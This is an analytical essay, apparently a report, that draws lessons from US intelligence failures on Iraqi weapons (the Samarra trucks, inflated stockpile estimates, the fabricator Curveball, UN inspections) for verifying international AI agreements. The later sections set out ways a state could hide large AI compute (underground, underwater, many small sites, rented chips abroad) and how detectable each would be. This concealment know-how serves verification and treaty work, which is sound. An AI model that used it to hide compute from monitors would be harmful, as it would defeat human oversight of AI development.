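2. The trucks meant that chemical weapons were present.
3. The trucks were involved in so many shipments that the army must already have chemical weapons in its supply system.
4. If the army had them, Iraq must have resumed production within the past year.

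Nobody had observed the production itself. The agencies named mustard gas, sarin, cyclosarin and VX in the 2002 Estimate because Iraq had made those agents before and, they thought, still could. Several human sources had reported that production had resumed, but analysts did not consider these reports highly reliable. The analysts later told Senate staff that they had relied mainly on the truck traffic. Some became more confident because they believed false reports of mobile biological laboratories.

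The fourth step was doubtful even if the other three were right. The agencies already believed that Iraq had hidden up to 100 tons of old chemical agent, and they had written in 2000 that mustard gas could have survived since the Gulf War. The army might therefore have been moving old shells. To rule that out, analysts needed to know that the shipments were too large to come from the old stock alone, but they could not see what was in the trucks.

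### How the stockpile estimate grew

In December 2000 the agencies estimated that Iraq had 100 tons of chemical agent or less. In October 2002 they raised the estimate to between 100 and 500 tons, "much of it added in the last year".

No intelligence report described a stockpile of that size. The 100-ton figure came from gaps in Iraq's accounts of its old weapons. Analysts chose 500 tons as a practical limit, based on how much agent Iraq could deliver and roughly how much it had held at the time of the Gulf War. They raised the estimate largely because of the trucks, reasoning that if Iraq was distributing newly made weapons, it must have more than they had thought.

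A State Department analyst later told Senate staff that the calculation behind the upper figure of 500 tons was very poor. He had not objected at the time because the agencies presented the figure only as a maximum. The agencies explained the calculation in a footnote but did not mention it in the key judgments at the front of the 2002 Estimate. A reader of those judgments would have seen a maximum five times as high as the old one and might reasonably have assumed that someone had found evidence of new weapons.

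As recently as September 2002, the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote that there was no reliable information on whether Iraq was producing or stockpiling chemical weapons. The agency mentioned the unusual munitions movements, but only as a sign that Iraq was distributing chemical weapons before an expected American attack. An army that expects an attack also moves its conventional ammunition, so the movements could have had nothing to do with chemical weapons.

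### Water and fire safety

A tanker truck at an ammunition depot could also be carrying water for fires, since ammunition can burn or explode whether or not it contains chemical agent. Analysts knew that tankers had often accompanied chemical shipments in the past. They also needed to know how often tankers were parked at depots without chemical weapons, because the trucks were weak evidence if tankers were common there.

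The trucks nevertheless became part of the public case for war. In *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council*, Powell (2003) showed an image of 15 bunkers at a depot called Taji and said that four held chemical munitions. He called the truck beside one bunker a "signature item" and one of the "sure signs" of chemical storage. In a second image, taken as United Nations inspectors arrived on December 22, the truck was gone. Powell presented this as evidence that Iraq had cleaned up the site.

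Five days before Powell gave the speech, the State Department's own intelligence bureau, INR, warned that the supposed decontamination vehicles were water trucks with legitimate uses (quoted in Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 2006). Iraq had told inspectors that suspicious activity at one site was an exercise in moving conventional explosives. INR called this explanation plausible and noted that a fire safety truck would commonly be present at such an event.

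Nine days after Powell's speech, the head of UNMOVIC also questioned the evidence about the trucks at a munitions depot, evidently Taji. Blix (2003), in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, pointed out that the two images were taken several weeks apart and said the reported movement "could just as easily have been a routine activity". The trucks could have left on any day between the two images, for reasons unrelated to the inspectors. Blix added that tips from intelligence agencies had led inspectors to conventional munitions at other sites, which showed that Iraq was moving ordinary arms around the country.

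After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group investigated the 11 suspect sites and searched in depth the two with the strongest signs of chemical weapons. It found no chemical munitions at either and identified plausible ordinary explanations for the traffic. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite images for the US government, reexamined the images of Al Musayyib. Using the Survey Group's inspections and interviews with former commanders, it concluded that they showed conventional maintenance and logistics.

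The other signs were little more reliable. A CIA review summarized by the Select Committee on Intelligence found that Iraq had used Samarra-type tankers to carry water at depots and had leveled the ground at one suspect site as a fire precaution. Iraqi troops had also commonly dug "decontamination trenches" for training. Some of these explanations came from Iraqi officers, who had reason to deny wrongdoing, and NGA could not confirm all of them from the images. But the officers' accounts, unlike the agencies' original explanation, fit the results of the searches.

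### The arithmetic of layered inference

The agencies' reasoning about the trucks was a layered inference, in which each judgment assumed that the previous one was true. The probability that all the judgments in such an inference are true is the product of their probabilities, each estimated given that the earlier ones are true.

If each of the four steps was 70 percent likely, the first two would both be true 49 percent of the time, the first three 34 percent, and all four only 24 percent. An analyst could fairly write "probably" at every step and still reach a conclusion that was probably false. For the conclusion to be 90 percent likely, each step would have to be about 97 percent likely.

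The agencies did not assign such numbers, and they were surely more than 70 percent confident that the images showed tankers. Iraq might also have resumed production even if the tankers carried only water. If analysts put the chance of production at 10 percent when the chain failed, they would add a tenth of the remaining 76 percent, for a total of about 32 percent. A 32 percent chance would justify concern, but not the agencies' assessment that Iraq "has begun" making four chemical agents.

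Layering also made the evidence seem broader than it was. Readers of the 2002 Estimate saw three findings: Iraq had resumed production, much of its stockpile was new, and it might have 500 tons. If each finding had a 30 percent chance of being wrong and they had rested on separate evidence, the chance that all three were wrong would have been less than 3 percent. But all three depended heavily on the trucks, so a single mistake about the trucks, with a 30 percent chance of occurring, could undermine them all.

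The Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that the agencies had not made this dependence clear. The WMD Commission did not object to using ordinary evidence such as trucks, but it wanted analysts to carry the uncertainty of each step into the next and to consider other explanations. Analysts studying Al Musayyib could have done both by asking why else a tanker might be at an ammunition depot, and then which of their other judgments would change if that explanation were true.

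### More photographs of the same trucks

The second mistake concerned the apparent increase in truck traffic, which may have reflected more frequent photography. Until 2000, American satellites photographed Iraq mainly to support military flights over the no-fly zones, where the United States and its allies barred Iraqi aircraft. In 2001 and 2002, the number of images taken of Iraq's suspected weapons programs more than doubled. In March 2002 the United States also expanded its coverage of Baghdad and suspected weapons sites, and analysts began to see the new truck traffic that same month.

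Not all of the analysts knew about the change. The agencies had not previously linked Al Musayyib to chemical or biological weapons, so satellites had not photographed it regularly before March 2002. The analysts therefore had no record of ordinary activity at the site to use as a baseline. They could tell that trucks were there in spring 2002, but not whether there were more than in spring 2001.

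Suppose a tanker visits a depot on one day in ten. If satellites photograph the depot on 20 days a year, analysts will see the tanker about twice. If satellites then photograph that depot and three similar ones on 50 days each, analysts will see tankers about 20 times. Sightings have grown tenfold, although tankers visit each depot no more often than before.

In *Case Study*, the WMD Commission concluded that the extra images might explain at least part of the apparent increase in Iraqi traffic, but it did not prove that traffic had stayed the same. Without earlier images of the depots, no one could tell how much of the increase was real. Analysts had nevertheless treated it as established and used it to argue that Iraq had recently produced new weapons.

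A similar effect may have increased the number of reports from informants. According to the Select Committee on Intelligence's summary, the CIA's postwar review found that intense interest in Iraq's weapons had lowered the standard for passing on such reports and brought in more of them from less credible sources. An agency that asks more people about a program will usually get more reports about it, whether or not the program is growing.

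### Separating a real increase from closer watching

The simplest check is to compare traffic only at the sites that analysts watched throughout the period. If traffic also rose at those sites, adding new sites cannot explain the increase. Analysts also have to divide the number of sightings by the number of images. In the example above, they saw a tanker in a tenth of the images both before and after coverage expanded, so they had no evidence of an increase.

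This second step works only if the timing of the images does not depend on the activity. Analysts who request extra images of a depot because a truck has just arrived will probably see trucks in a larger share of them. They should compare only images taken on a regular schedule.

One of Powell's claims was more useful because it compared activity at a site with what was usual there. He said that a convoy of trucks had appeared at a site linked to biological weapons two days before inspections resumed, that such convoys were very rare there, and that the United States monitored the site regularly. If that was accurate, the convoy was a change from the baseline, but it did not show what the trucks were carrying. Powell conceded that the United States did not know.

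If Iraq had moved chemical weapons to depots that nobody had watched, a comparison limited to familiar sites would have missed them. Analysts should therefore report newly watched sites separately and, where possible, look for older images of them. The first regular image of a depot can show that a truck was there that day, but not whether it had just arrived.

### A surge in known data centers

Assessors could make the same mistake with AI data centers. Epoch AI's public database covered 13 sites, all in the United States, when it launched in November 2025. By late 2026, it covered 96, including some in other countries. Someone who treated the database as a complete count could conclude that the number of large AI data centers had grown more than sevenfold in about a year.

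Part of that increase came from adding sites that already existed. Epoch AI estimated that the first 13 sites in its database held about 15 percent of the AI compute that manufacturers had delivered worldwide, and it later estimated that the database covered 46 percent. That change in coverage would have roughly tripled the compute in the database even if the world's AI compute had not grown.

AI compute has grown quickly. The leading data centers had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2024, while Colossus 2 had 1.1 million in late 2026. An assessor therefore has to separate real growth from an apparent increase, which could arise if a tracker expanded its coverage of a hypothetical country from 10 sites to 40.

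| Sites | Power in year 1 (megawatts) | Power in year 2 (megawatts) | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 sites tracked in both years | 2,000 | 2,600 | +30% |
| 25 existing sites added in year 2 | Not counted | 4,400 | Unknown |
| 5 sites built since year 1 | Did not exist | 1,000 | New |
| All sites in the database | 2,000 | 8,000 | +300% |

The database total has quadrupled, but the sites tracked in both years grew by only 30 percent. If old satellite images show that the 25 added sites already had 4,000 megawatts in year 1, the country's real total rose by a third, from 6,000 to 8,000 megawatts. The five new sites account for half of that increase, and an assessor who checked only the original 10 sites for a hidden project would have missed them.

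This history is easier to fill in for data centers than it was for truck traffic, because anyone can look up older images, and a building and its cooling equipment stay in place for years, while a truck may stay for an hour. Older images are much less useful for working out whether a finished site has become busier.

An assessor can also see a false change by comparing a forecast with a later estimate. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Epoch AI's late-2026 figure was 1.1 million. The later figure is about a fifth lower because the site's owner had installed fewer chips than Epoch AI expected or because Epoch AI had revised its estimate, not because the site had lost chips.

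A real increase may also be ordinary. If most large data centers in a country grew by 30 percent, growth of 35 percent at a suspect site would not be unusual. The assessor should compare the site with similar sites over the same period, as well as with its own past.

### From a new electrical load to a hidden AGI effort

Suppose utility records show that an industrial site has begun drawing another 130 megawatts, enough for about 100,000 H100s. An assessor who already suspected a hidden AGI effort might reason that the new load is powering AI chips, that the chips are training a model, and that the model is a step toward AGI. The percentages below are invented to show how the uncertainty builds up.

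| Step | Chance if the earlier steps are true | Chance that every step so far is true |
|---|---|---|
| The load is really new | 90% | 90% |
| It comes from AI chips | 80% | 72% |
| The chips are training one large model | 50% | 36% |
| The training belongs to a hidden AGI effort | 5% | 1.8% |

The load might only be new to the assessor, for instance because the utility has started to publish more detailed records. It might also come from a cryptocurrency mine or a factory. Even at a known AI data center, more power does not always mean more chips. Epoch AI puts the typical average load at 60 to 80 percent of capacity, and a site that went from the bottom of that range to the top would draw a third more power with no new equipment.

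An assessor can also rely too heavily on features of the building. FAS drew its general descriptions of large data centers mainly from American sites run by frontier AI developers, and it warns that they are guidelines, not strict rules. An assessor who saw a certain arrangement of generators at a few famous training sites and then treated it as a sign of training everywhere would repeat the mistake made with the Samarra truck. The assessor would need to know how often the same arrangement appears at data centers used for other work.

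Inferring training from the presence of chips is even less reliable, because the chips may be running experiments or finished models instead. Epoch AI also counts buildings as one data center if they have the same owner or operator and are near each other, usually within 10 kilometers, whether or not a network connects them. So the chips at a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents may not all be able to work on the same model.

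The last step is the weakest, because training for a commercial model and training for a hidden AGI effort can look the same. Better measurements also improve this step least. If the assessor proved that the load was new and came from AI chips, the final probability would rise only from 1.8 to 2.5 percent. If the assessor then used a meter inside the site to prove that the chips were training one large model, the probability would reach 5 percent.

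The 5 percent figure is a judgment about what share of large training runs belong to hidden AGI efforts, and nothing measured at the site supports it. If the assessor had started with 20 percent, the final figure would have been 7.2 percent, four times as high, on the same evidence. An assessor who asks only whether the site is running a large undeclared training run can leave this step out, and the weakest remaining step could then be tested with a meter.

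## Handling missing evidence, suspected concealment and human sources

When an assessor searches for a suspected program and finds nothing, either the program does not exist or its owner has hidden it well. Before the Iraq war, American analysts assumed concealment so readily that almost no search result could have changed their minds. They also trusted an informant whose story explained why the searches kept failing.

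### How the agencies used concealment

Iraq had hidden its earlier programs, so the agencies had good reason to be suspicious, and analysts came to treat every new denial as further deception. When Iraq said that its aluminum tubes were for rockets, for example, they called this a cover story. The WMD Commission wrote in *Case Study* that the analysts had built a theory that "almost could not be disproved", because they counted both confirming and contradictory facts in its favor.

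In effect, the analysts wanted proof that Iraq did not have weapons, which Iraq could hardly provide. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical and biological weapons soon after the Gulf War. Only a handful of Saddam Hussein's closest advisers knew about some of these decisions. The secrecy left much the same gaps in Iraq's accounts as keeping the weapons would have.

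The agencies also overstated some of the gaps in the evidence. The 2002 Estimate said they had no evidence that Iraq had destroyed four aircraft tanks built to spray biological agents. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence pointed out that UNSCOM had inspected the remains of three of them. UNSCOM could not confirm that Iraq had built only four, but that is a separate question from whether Iraq had destroyed those four.

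A gap in the records deserves more attention when the records around it are complete. In 1996 a former Iraqi security officer claimed that Iraq had sent 1,600 prisoners to a unit near al-Haditha for chemical and biological experiments. Transfer files from a prison thought to be involved were missing for the period in question, although the files from before and after were in order. That was a reason to investigate, but the agencies went further and suggested that the site was probably a facility near the Qadisiyah reservoir. A Defense Intelligence Agency analyst later admitted that "perhaps we were stretching" and that very little suggested the facility had a biological weapons role.

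The agencies stated with high confidence in the 2002 Estimate that they were seeing only a portion of Iraq's weapons programs because Iraq was hiding the rest. They also claimed that Iraq had a national deception program to protect its biological weapons. As evidence, they cited reports of code words, one of which dated from before the Gulf War, and Iraq's use of front companies to import equipment. But Iraq used front companies for many imports, including consumer goods. The committee saw no intelligence showing that such a program existed in 2002.

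### Deciding beforehand what a failed search is worth

Assessors can avoid this trap by writing down, before they search, what they should see if the program exists and how likely the search is to reveal it. If the search finds nothing, they then have to accept that as evidence against the program, and the better the search was, the stronger that evidence is.

Suppose analysts think there is a 50 percent chance that a country has mobile weapons plants, and a 60 percent chance that their search would find one if the plants exist. In 100 such cases, 50 countries would have plants, and the search would find nothing in 20 of them. It would also find nothing in the 50 countries without plants. A failed search therefore leaves a 20 in 70 chance, or 29 percent, that the plants exist. If the search had only a 10 percent chance of finding existing plants, a failed search would lower the chance that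 they exist only to 47 percent.

A failed search should never make analysts more confident that the plants exist, even if the search was too poor to lower their confidence much. The CIA made this mistake in a memorandum to a senior policymaker about Iraq's supposed mobile plants, writing that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden." The Commission remarked that the analysts seemed never to have considered that there might be nothing to find.

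Repeated searches strengthen the evidence only if they could fail for different reasons. Three independent searches like the stronger one above would reduce the chance to 6 percent. But if all three covered the same roads and the plants were elsewhere, the second and third would add almost nothing.

A government will deny having a secret program whether or not it has one, so a bare denial is weak evidence either way. Analysts were right not to take Iraq's word, but they should not have counted its denials as confirmation of a secret program. A denial is more useful when it includes checkable details, such as the dimensions of a rocket.

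### Curveball

Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer seeking asylum abroad. He told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq had built seven mobile plants, on trucks and rail cars, to make biological agents, and that one had started production in 1997. The service would not let American officials question him, but it passed its records to the Defense HUMINT Service, the Pentagon's branch for human sources, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001.

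In December 2000 the agencies wrote that they could not confirm his claims, for which he was the only source. By September 2002 the director of the CIA was telling senators "we know" that Iraq could make biological agents in mobile units. In the 2002 Estimate the agencies attributed this finding to multiple sources, but the others had supplied only one report each. One of them withdrew his claim in 2003. Another had links to an Iraqi exile group, and the Defense HUMINT Service had warned in May 2002 that he was a fabricator. But the service did not withdraw his report, and analysts began using it again two months later.

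Analysts had several reasons to believe Curveball. His descriptions were detailed and technically sound, and American contractors who copied the design found that it worked. UNSCOM had also found Iraqi military documents that discussed mobile fermentation. He said Iraq had switched to mobile plants in 1995 to evade inspectors, which fitted what analysts already believed and explained why nobody had found a factory. But the working design and the documents showed only that Iraq could have built such plants or had considered doing so.

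In 2001 two foreign intelligence services pointed out that satellite images of a site Curveball had described showed a wall across the route the trailers supposedly took. The analysts set this aside and speculated that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites. When the CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, he could not explain the wall.

Nobody had properly checked Curveball himself. The Defense HUMINT Service considered itself only a conduit and left analysts to decide whether to believe him. Analysts could judge whether the plants he described would work, but they could not tell whether he had been where he said he was. After the war, investigators learned that his employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said his office had started the mobile program. He also said he was present at a 1998 accident that killed 12 workers, but travel records showed he was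 not in Iraq at the time. The CIA concluded that he had made up his reports, probably to obtain asylum.

Some officials had doubted Curveball much earlier. In the autumn of 2002, a representative of the service that handled him told a CIA division chief that he might be a fabricator. At a meeting that December, one of the chief's officers argued that the supposed confirmation showed only that Curveball had been to a place he described, not that he knew of any weapons work there. A biological weapons analyst defended Curveball and won the argument. Officials later disagreed about how far up the CIA these doubts went, but the Commission found no evidence that anyone had told Powell about them before he used Curveball's claims at the United Nations.

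### How one source influenced several judgments

Curveball's reports also affected judgments that seemed to rest on separate evidence. The agencies gave the Senate committee 14 reports to support their claim that Iraq could make dried biological agents. Only one clearly linked the equipment to a weapons program, and it came from Curveball. He also provided the only clear link between Iraq's own manufacture of biological equipment and a weapons program after 1991. In both cases, the remaining evidence showed only ordinary dual-use equipment.

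Curveball's reports also affected judgments about chemical weapons. Some chemical analysts had doubted that Iraq had large stockpiles, but reports of a hidden biological program made them more willing to believe in a hidden chemical one. One CIA analyst told the Commission that much of the confidence about chemical weapons was based on confidence about biological weapons. This was reasonable, because a government hiding one program might be hiding another, but it meant that if Curveball was lying, the analysts had to lower their confidence in both. Readers of the 2002 Estimate could not see that the chemical judgment depended partly on the biological one.

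This borrowed confidence may also have made weak chemical sources easier to accept. An Iraqi chemist claimed that Iraq had built a combined nuclear, biological and chemical weapon. Analysts recognized this as absurd but still accepted his claim that Iraq had learned to stabilize VX. Another source said that a castor oil factory could help make sarin. Castor beans yield ricin, not sarin, so the analysts decided he must have meant a factory that could produce both. A truthful source can get a technical point wrong, but analysts who correct only the errors that weaken a story will make any source look more reliable than he is.

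### Where a large AI project could hide

With AI compute, an assessor has to ask how likely a search would be to find a hidden project if one existed. That likelihood depends on how the owner hides the project.

| Hiding place | What outsiders may miss | What they may still find |
|---|---|---|
| Underground | The building and the chips | Excavation, a large power supply, heat leaving the site |
| Underwater | The finished site | Construction of the vessels, cable-laying ships, repair visits |
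| Many small sites | The size of the whole project | Chip purchases, network links, a larger staff |
| A legitimate data center | What the chips are doing | Power use or records that do not match the declared work |
| Rented chips abroad | The real customer | Contracts, payments and the operator's usage records |

The last two options don't require hiding a building. A customer who rents abroad doesn't have to smuggle or house any chips, but depends on a foreign company that knows how many chips the customer is using. The assessor's government may be on good terms with that company's country and able to request the company's records. It is much less likely to get records from the rival itself.

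In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) studied one of the more unusual ways to hide AI compute. They reviewed existing underwater data centers, worked out what a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need, and estimated whether heat, sound or satellite images would reveal it. They relied on rough calculations and did not run tests at sea.

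Power and cooling turned out to be manageable. The cluster would need 150 to 200 megawatts, and undersea cables already carry much more. In a Microsoft test at a depth of 11 meters, cooling used only 3 percent of the facility's power. But the cluster would be far larger than anything built underwater so far. Teague and colleagues assumed 75 to 100 sealed pods of 2 megawatts each, while the largest module in Microsoft's tests drew 0.24 megawatts.

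Repairs would be the main difficulty. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Technicians often fix these faults by hand, for instance by cleaning or reconnecting a cable, but they can't do that inside a sealed pod on the seabed. In Microsoft's two-year undersea test, fewer than 1 percent of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, but sealing the pods would not prevent faults in the optical connections. An owner could install many spare chips and links at great expense and would still expect long delays.

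### Detecting an underwater site

Teague and colleagues estimated how much such a site would warm the water:

temperature rise = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of the site × depth of mixing)

If a site 100 meters wide released 200 megawatts of heat into the sea, and the heat mixed to a depth of 10 meters, a current of 0.17 meters a second would keep the water's temperature rise to about 0.3°C. The sea's surface temperature naturally varies by about that much, and coastal currents are usually faster. A thermal satellite would have a better chance of detecting the site in nearly still water, such as a lake, where the rise could be between 0.7 and 2.4°C.

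The site's transformers would also hum, and a listening device might detect the sound from 5 to 20 kilometers away, although the estimate of the hum's loudness is very uncertain. Because a country's territorial waters extend 22 kilometers from its coast, a foreign government would probably have to place the device inside them, secretly or with permission. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations produce a similar hum, so the sound alone would not identify a data center.

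Satellites would be most likely to detect the site during construction. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which takes similar skills to building the pods. About 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables such a site needs. Monitors can usually track these ships, but they could miss a cable laid before they began watching, or one that looked like part of an ordinary commercial project. Regular repair visits might still expose the site.

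These estimates help an assessor decide how much weight to give a failed search. If a thermal satellite finds nothing in fast-moving water, the assessor has learned almost nothing. If monitors have watched the relevant shipyards and cable ships for years and seen nothing unusual, that is fairly good evidence against a large underwater site.

Teague and colleagues conclude that a country would probably find it easier to hide a data center underground or in an ordinary industrial building, because technicians could reach the equipment and trucks could deliver it in normal shipments. That seems right, but they did not make similar calculations for these alternatives. An underground site with the same chips would still have to get rid of at least 150 megawatts of heat, without the sea to carry it away.

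### Many small sites

With decentralized training, a rival could avoid building one large site. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each would have 100,000 in total, but each site would need only about 6.5 megawatts of facility power, which is as much as many ordinary industrial buildings use.

The difficulty is that the chips have to exchange results regularly to keep training the same model. Llama 3's largest version has 405 billion internal numbers, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Sending them all once over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 65 seconds. If each training step took one second and the sites exchanged everything after every step, they would spend nearly all their time waiting. If they exchanged results only every 500 steps, waiting would add 13 percent to the training time.

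Developers can therefore train over slow connections if they exchange results less often or compress them. But the separate copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which can make training less effective. The practical limit depends on how much extra computation a developer needs to make up for this, which the example above doesn't show.

Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024 that better methods would allow many data centers to act as one, and that even sites with about 5,000 chips might contribute to a large training run. They thought developers would still prefer a few large sites unless an agreement prohibited large runs. This was a forecast, so to judge how well such training works at the frontier, an assessor would still need results from a very large model trained across distant sites, including the model's quality and how much computation the developer wasted.

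Small sites are individually harder to find, but having more of them creates more chances for discovery. If each of 20 sites had a 5 percent chance of exposure in a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one came to light would be 64 percent. Even then, the assessor might see only a modest data center with no sign that it belonged to something larger.

### Falling compute needs

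The absence of a giant site is most reassuring if a rival would need one to succeed. That need becomes less certain as developers find ways to train equally capable models with less computation.

By the earlier estimate, 100,000 H100s would take about 88 days to repeat the training of Grok 4. If better methods halved the required computation every year, 12,500 chips could get the same result in the same time three years later, using about 16 megawatts. If the requirement instead fell every year to a third of the previous year's level, about 3,700 chips and 5 megawatts would be enough. These rates are only illustrative, but they show how quickly a search for sites above 100 megawatts could become useless for ruling out a model of a given ability.

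Suppose an assessor puts the chance of a hidden project at 20 percent. If the project needs a giant site that a search would find 80 percent of the time, a failed search reduces the chance to about 5 percent. If it could use a 16-megawatt site that a search would find only 10 percent of the time, a failed search reduces the chance only to 18 percent.

Large sites still matter, because leading developers also use better methods and keep increasing their compute. A rival trying to overtake them would probably want as much compute as possible, including for experiments that never become finished models. Not finding a giant site is therefore better evidence against an attempt to overtake the leaders than against one to match what they can do today.

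Nobody knows how much compute AGI would require, so it is unclear which of these cases applies to a hidden AGI effort. An assessor should report the date of the search and the smallest site it could reliably have found, and repeat the calculation when training methods improve. Otherwise, policymakers may rely on an old search that could reliably find only sites much larger than a rival now needs.

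### Insiders and whistleblowers

People who work on a project can reveal things that satellites can't, such as what the chips are doing and what the managers want the model for. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews would probably be effective, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls their effectiveness unclear. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, while interviews depend on how well those people can lie.

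The more cautious view seems better for a hidden national project. A technician may know that a data center holds 5,000 chips without knowing that 19 other data centers are being used for the same model. The few people who understand the whole project are also likely to be the most trusted and closely watched. In Iraq, even many senior people did not know the truth. After the war, generals and defense officials told investigators that they had believed there was a plan to use chemical weapons, although they knew nothing about it themselves.

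The absence of whistleblowers is some evidence against a large project if many employees would know about it and could speak safely, but it is much weaker evidence in a country that might punish whistleblowers' families. Companies in freer countries can also discourage employees from speaking, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that some leading AI companies have suppressed whistleblowers. An assessor should estimate how many people would know about a project, and how many of them could safely talk, before treating silence as reassuring.

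A source like Curveball could easily appear in AI. An engineer might leave an AI company in a rival country, ask for asylum and say that its government is training a secret model across 20 disguised sites. He could learn much of the necessary technical detail from published research. Experts might find his account feasible, and it would explain why satellites had found no giant data center. If a friendly intelligence service questioned him and passed on 100 separate reports, his story might seem well supported even though every report came from him.

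An honest insider could cause a similar error. The engineer might have worked at one of the sites and seen a large model in training, but only heard from colleagues that it was part of an AGI effort. One of the agencies' sources on Iraq's chemical weapons likewise had no personal knowledge of the weapons and repeated what he had heard from well-placed contacts in Baghdad. Interviewers should record separately what a person saw, what he heard from others and what he concluded.

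Analysts should check a human source's employment and travel records and ask him for details he could not have found in published sources. He might know when a building began drawing power, what cooling it uses or when a major fault stopped the work. Before comparing his answers with other evidence, the analysts should decide what a mismatch would mean. If he described an entrance but satellite images showed none, they could not then dismiss the images as deception without separate evidence of deception.

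Analysts should count independent human sources rather than reports, and list every judgment that depends on each source. If a source turned out to be lying, they could then correct all the affected judgments. The Commission found that American agencies had no electronic system for tracing which finished assessments relied on which source.

A source's claims about a site's purpose need particular caution. If an engineer turns out to be right about the number of chips there, his description of the site becomes more believable, but he still may not have known what the project was for.

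## Checking on site

Inspectors can enter buildings, take samples and interview staff, so they can settle some questions that satellites, purchase records and informants leave open. Iraq readmitted United Nations inspectors in November 2002, after almost four years without them. The UN team, UNMOVIC, looked for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled the nuclear side. Both left on March 18, 2003, the day before the war began.

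According to Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, including 88 never inspected before. The IAEA carried out another 237 at 148 sites. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (2003), which contains UNMOVIC's report for that winter, records that the teams arrived without notice and almost always got in promptly. They saw no convincing evidence that Iraq knew in advance where they were going.

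The teams set a new baseline at sites that inspectors had visited before 1998. They recorded the purpose and contents of each building, checked equipment that earlier inspectors had tagged, and talked to staff. By the end of February they had collected more than 200 chemical and 100 biological samples and screened three quarters of them. The results were consistent with Iraq's declarations.

UNMOVIC found prohibited items. The most important were the Al Samoud 2 missiles, which had flown as far as 183 kilometers, past the 150-kilometer limit. Iraq had declared the missiles itself, and it destroyed about 70 of them under UNMOVIC's supervision. Inspectors also found a few empty rocket warheads designed for chemical agents and a laboratory quantity of a mustard gas ingredient. In *An Update on Inspection*, Blix (2003) told the Security Council that Iraq might have overlooked the warheads since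 1991, as it claimed, or that they might be "the tip of a submerged iceberg".

Inspectors found no sign of the mobile or underground weapons plants that intelligence agencies had reported. Blix's *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* (2003) says that they found mobile food-testing laboratories, mobile workshops and containers of seed-processing equipment, and that they used ground-penetrating radar at several locations. But UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) cautions that Iraq had thousands of suitable trucks, that Iraqi staff could easily have taken a mobile plant apart, and that inspectors might have missed a hidden entrance. The searches for hidden plants were therefore weaker evidence than the visits to known ones.

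### The suspect chemical and vaccine plants

The IAEA (2003) announced that the chlorine plant at Fallujah II was not working when an UNMOVIC team visited on January 17. This supports the director's later statement that chlorine production had stopped months before the war. Another team visited two days later with an instrument for analyzing metals.

Iraq had already told UNMOVIC that it had repaired chemical equipment that UNSCOM had made it destroy, and had installed it at Fallujah to produce chlorine and phenol. UNMOVIC confirmed that Iraq had reinstalled eight pieces of prohibited chemical equipment, probably the same ones, and decided that Iraq should destroy them, but the inspectors left before that happened. Iraq had no right to bring the equipment back, whatever it was making with it, so the decision did not mean that UNMOVIC had found the plant to be producing weapons.

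Inspectors visited the vaccine plant at Dawrah on November 28, their second day of work. The IAEA (2002) reported that a good deal of dual-use production equipment remained there and that the team took samples. Staff told the team that some equipment had gone to another facility. Trucks removing equipment from a former weapons plant would have looked like concealment on a satellite image, but inspectors on site could ask about the move. They went on to a small veterinary medicine facility north of Baghdad the same day.

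By January 19, UNMOVIC had visited the Amiriyah vaccine institute three times. On the third visit, according to the IAEA (2003), the team inspected three warehouses, refrigerated trucks and several containers. UN News' *UN inspections pick up pace in Iraq* reports that inspectors had also questioned a former director, taken an inventory and collected samples. The inspectors could look inside the extra storage, whose purpose the American agencies had tried to infer from its size.

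UNMOVIC reported in March 2003 that Iraq's chemical industry had grown only modestly since 1998, with some repaired facilities and no significant new plants. Staffing in the biological industries had risen by 10 to 20 percent. Inspectors had found no prohibited work. UNMOVIC still wanted budgets, import papers, employment records and equipment logs before it would vouch for the dual-use plants, because a visit shows only what a plant is doing that day.

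### How governments treated the results

On January 27, Blix said Iraq was cooperating on process, mainly by opening its sites, but not on substance, which meant handing over weapons or proving that none remained. Governments could emphasize whichever part of his assessment suited them.

The British Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003* quotes a statement from that winter of the American position, which was that Saddam Hussein had the weapons and the inspectors were there to report whether he was fully cooperating. On this view, an empty warehouse could not count in Iraq's favor, because the weapons had to be somewhere else. In *Iraq*, a report for American legislators, the Congressional Research Service later asked whether the inspections had been a trip-wire for military action or part of a continuing disarmament process.

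Blix reported again on March 7, 12 days before the war began. He estimated that the main remaining disarmament questions would take months to resolve, not weeks or years, even if Iraq helped actively. Both supporters and opponents of war took his findings as confirmation of their views, according to DW's *U.N. Security Council No Closer to Agreement* (2003). Many Council members had seen the report beforehand and arrived with prepared statements.

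Less than four months of inspections could not rule out a few hidden tons of chemical agent, but they were fairly good evidence against large-scale production at the plants the agencies had named. A government willing to learn from the inspections could have revised the agencies' judgments site by site.

### The weapons Iraq could not account for

Iraq's old stocks were harder to settle than its plants. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed many of its weapons, although the United Nations required it to do so under supervision. Iraq said that it had destroyed most of the documents as well. Inspectors were left trying to balance an account:

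unexplained stock = amount made or imported − amount used − amount verifiably destroyed

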